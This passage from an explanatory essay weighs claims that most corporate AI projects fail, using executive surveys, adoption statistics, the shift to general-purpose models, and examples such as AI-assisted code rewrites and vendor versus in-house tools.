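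The second half of Walch's sentence, about payoff, has held up better. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey, 61% of organisations reported no effect on enterprise-wide earnings.

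AI use is also fairly shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, in which 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Firms that used it more broadly performed better commercially, but it's unclear which caused which, since successful firms can afford more experiments.

Slow profits don't prove that an AI project has failed. According to the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, most businesses using AI say it has made their workforce more productive, but most have seen no change in revenue yet. If AI helps an employee finish a report an hour early, that hour won't show up in the accounts unless the company finds a use for it. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, a modest forecast by the industry's standards.

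The claim that most AI projects fail implies a limit on AI adoption, which is partly right. Adoption has risen wherever official statisticians have measured it, despite failed pilots, but most companies still can't show a large financial return.

### What general-purpose models changed

The diagnosis is most dated in what it says about data. A company that wanted software to sort customer complaints in 2018 usually had to collect thousands of old complaints, have staff label them, and train a model on the result. If the labels were bad, the model was too. A general-purpose model is already trained, so the company can write an instruction, add a few examples if necessary, and try it on real complaints the same afternoon.

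In Gartner's 2018 survey, which reflects the old way, respondents named a lack of good training data as their top challenge and spent an average of $1.3 million developing each AI project. In the UK research, 85% of businesses that had adopted AI used text tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and only 21% used more complex machine learning. Much of the 2024 list's advice about training data therefore no longer applies to most adopters.

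Data still causes trouble in a different way, because a general model lacks information about a company's contracts or customers until someone supplies it. Users told Challapally and colleagues that their tools needed too much context each time and didn't learn from feedback. Those pilots ran on models from 2024, as Wiblin notes, so the complaints may already be less common.

AI trials now cost less. One lawyer in the MIT study had a $50,000 contract-analysis tool at her firm but kept going back to ChatGPT, which cost $20 a month. Vendors now do part of the upkeep by retraining the model, though a careful customer has to retest its own system whenever the vendor releases a new version.

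Unclear goals are as much of a problem as ever. In an example from RAND, executives ask for a model to set a product's price. The company wants the price that earns the most profit, but the engineers build a model that finds the price that sells the most units. Making that model more accurate wouldn't fix the mistake. Poor management is also still a problem. In UQ Business School's *Question the hype*, Evan Shellshear and Doug Gray describe a firm that built a model to predict home-loan defaults without involving its actuaries or its IT team. The model failed.

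The big software rewrites of 2026 fit this pattern. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) reports that GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent took about three and a half months and $120,000 of AI use. Neither team had to collect training data, and both had an unusually clear goal because the old program already showed what the new one should do. Two successes can't establish a success rate, and people rarely write up the rewrites they abandon.

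Walch's source fits her diagnosis poorly. Challapally and colleagues call it a myth that data, legal issues, risk or model quality hold companies back, and say that talent isn't the main barrier either. Their respondents' highest-rated obstacle was unwillingness to adopt new tools, which is on neither list. But workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, so they were probably resisting the tools their employers had chosen.

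The warning about vendors' sales pitches is sensible, but it also needs qualifying, because it could suggest that building a tool in-house is safer. In the MIT interviews, tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for internal builds. The researchers caution that companies that choose partners may simply be more capable, and the researchers' own interest in selling such tools is another reason for doubt. But Gartner's survey pointed the same way seven years earlier, when 63% of the more successful organisations used commercial products.

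Cognilytica's diagnosis of why AI projects fail is partly right. Its advice on goals and realistic trials is still good, but its emphasis on training data suits a shrinking share of projects, and it leaves out the staff who have to use the result. No one knows whether following the advice prevents failure. To find out, researchers would have to count the same mistakes in successful projects, many of which probably also had messy data and vague goals.
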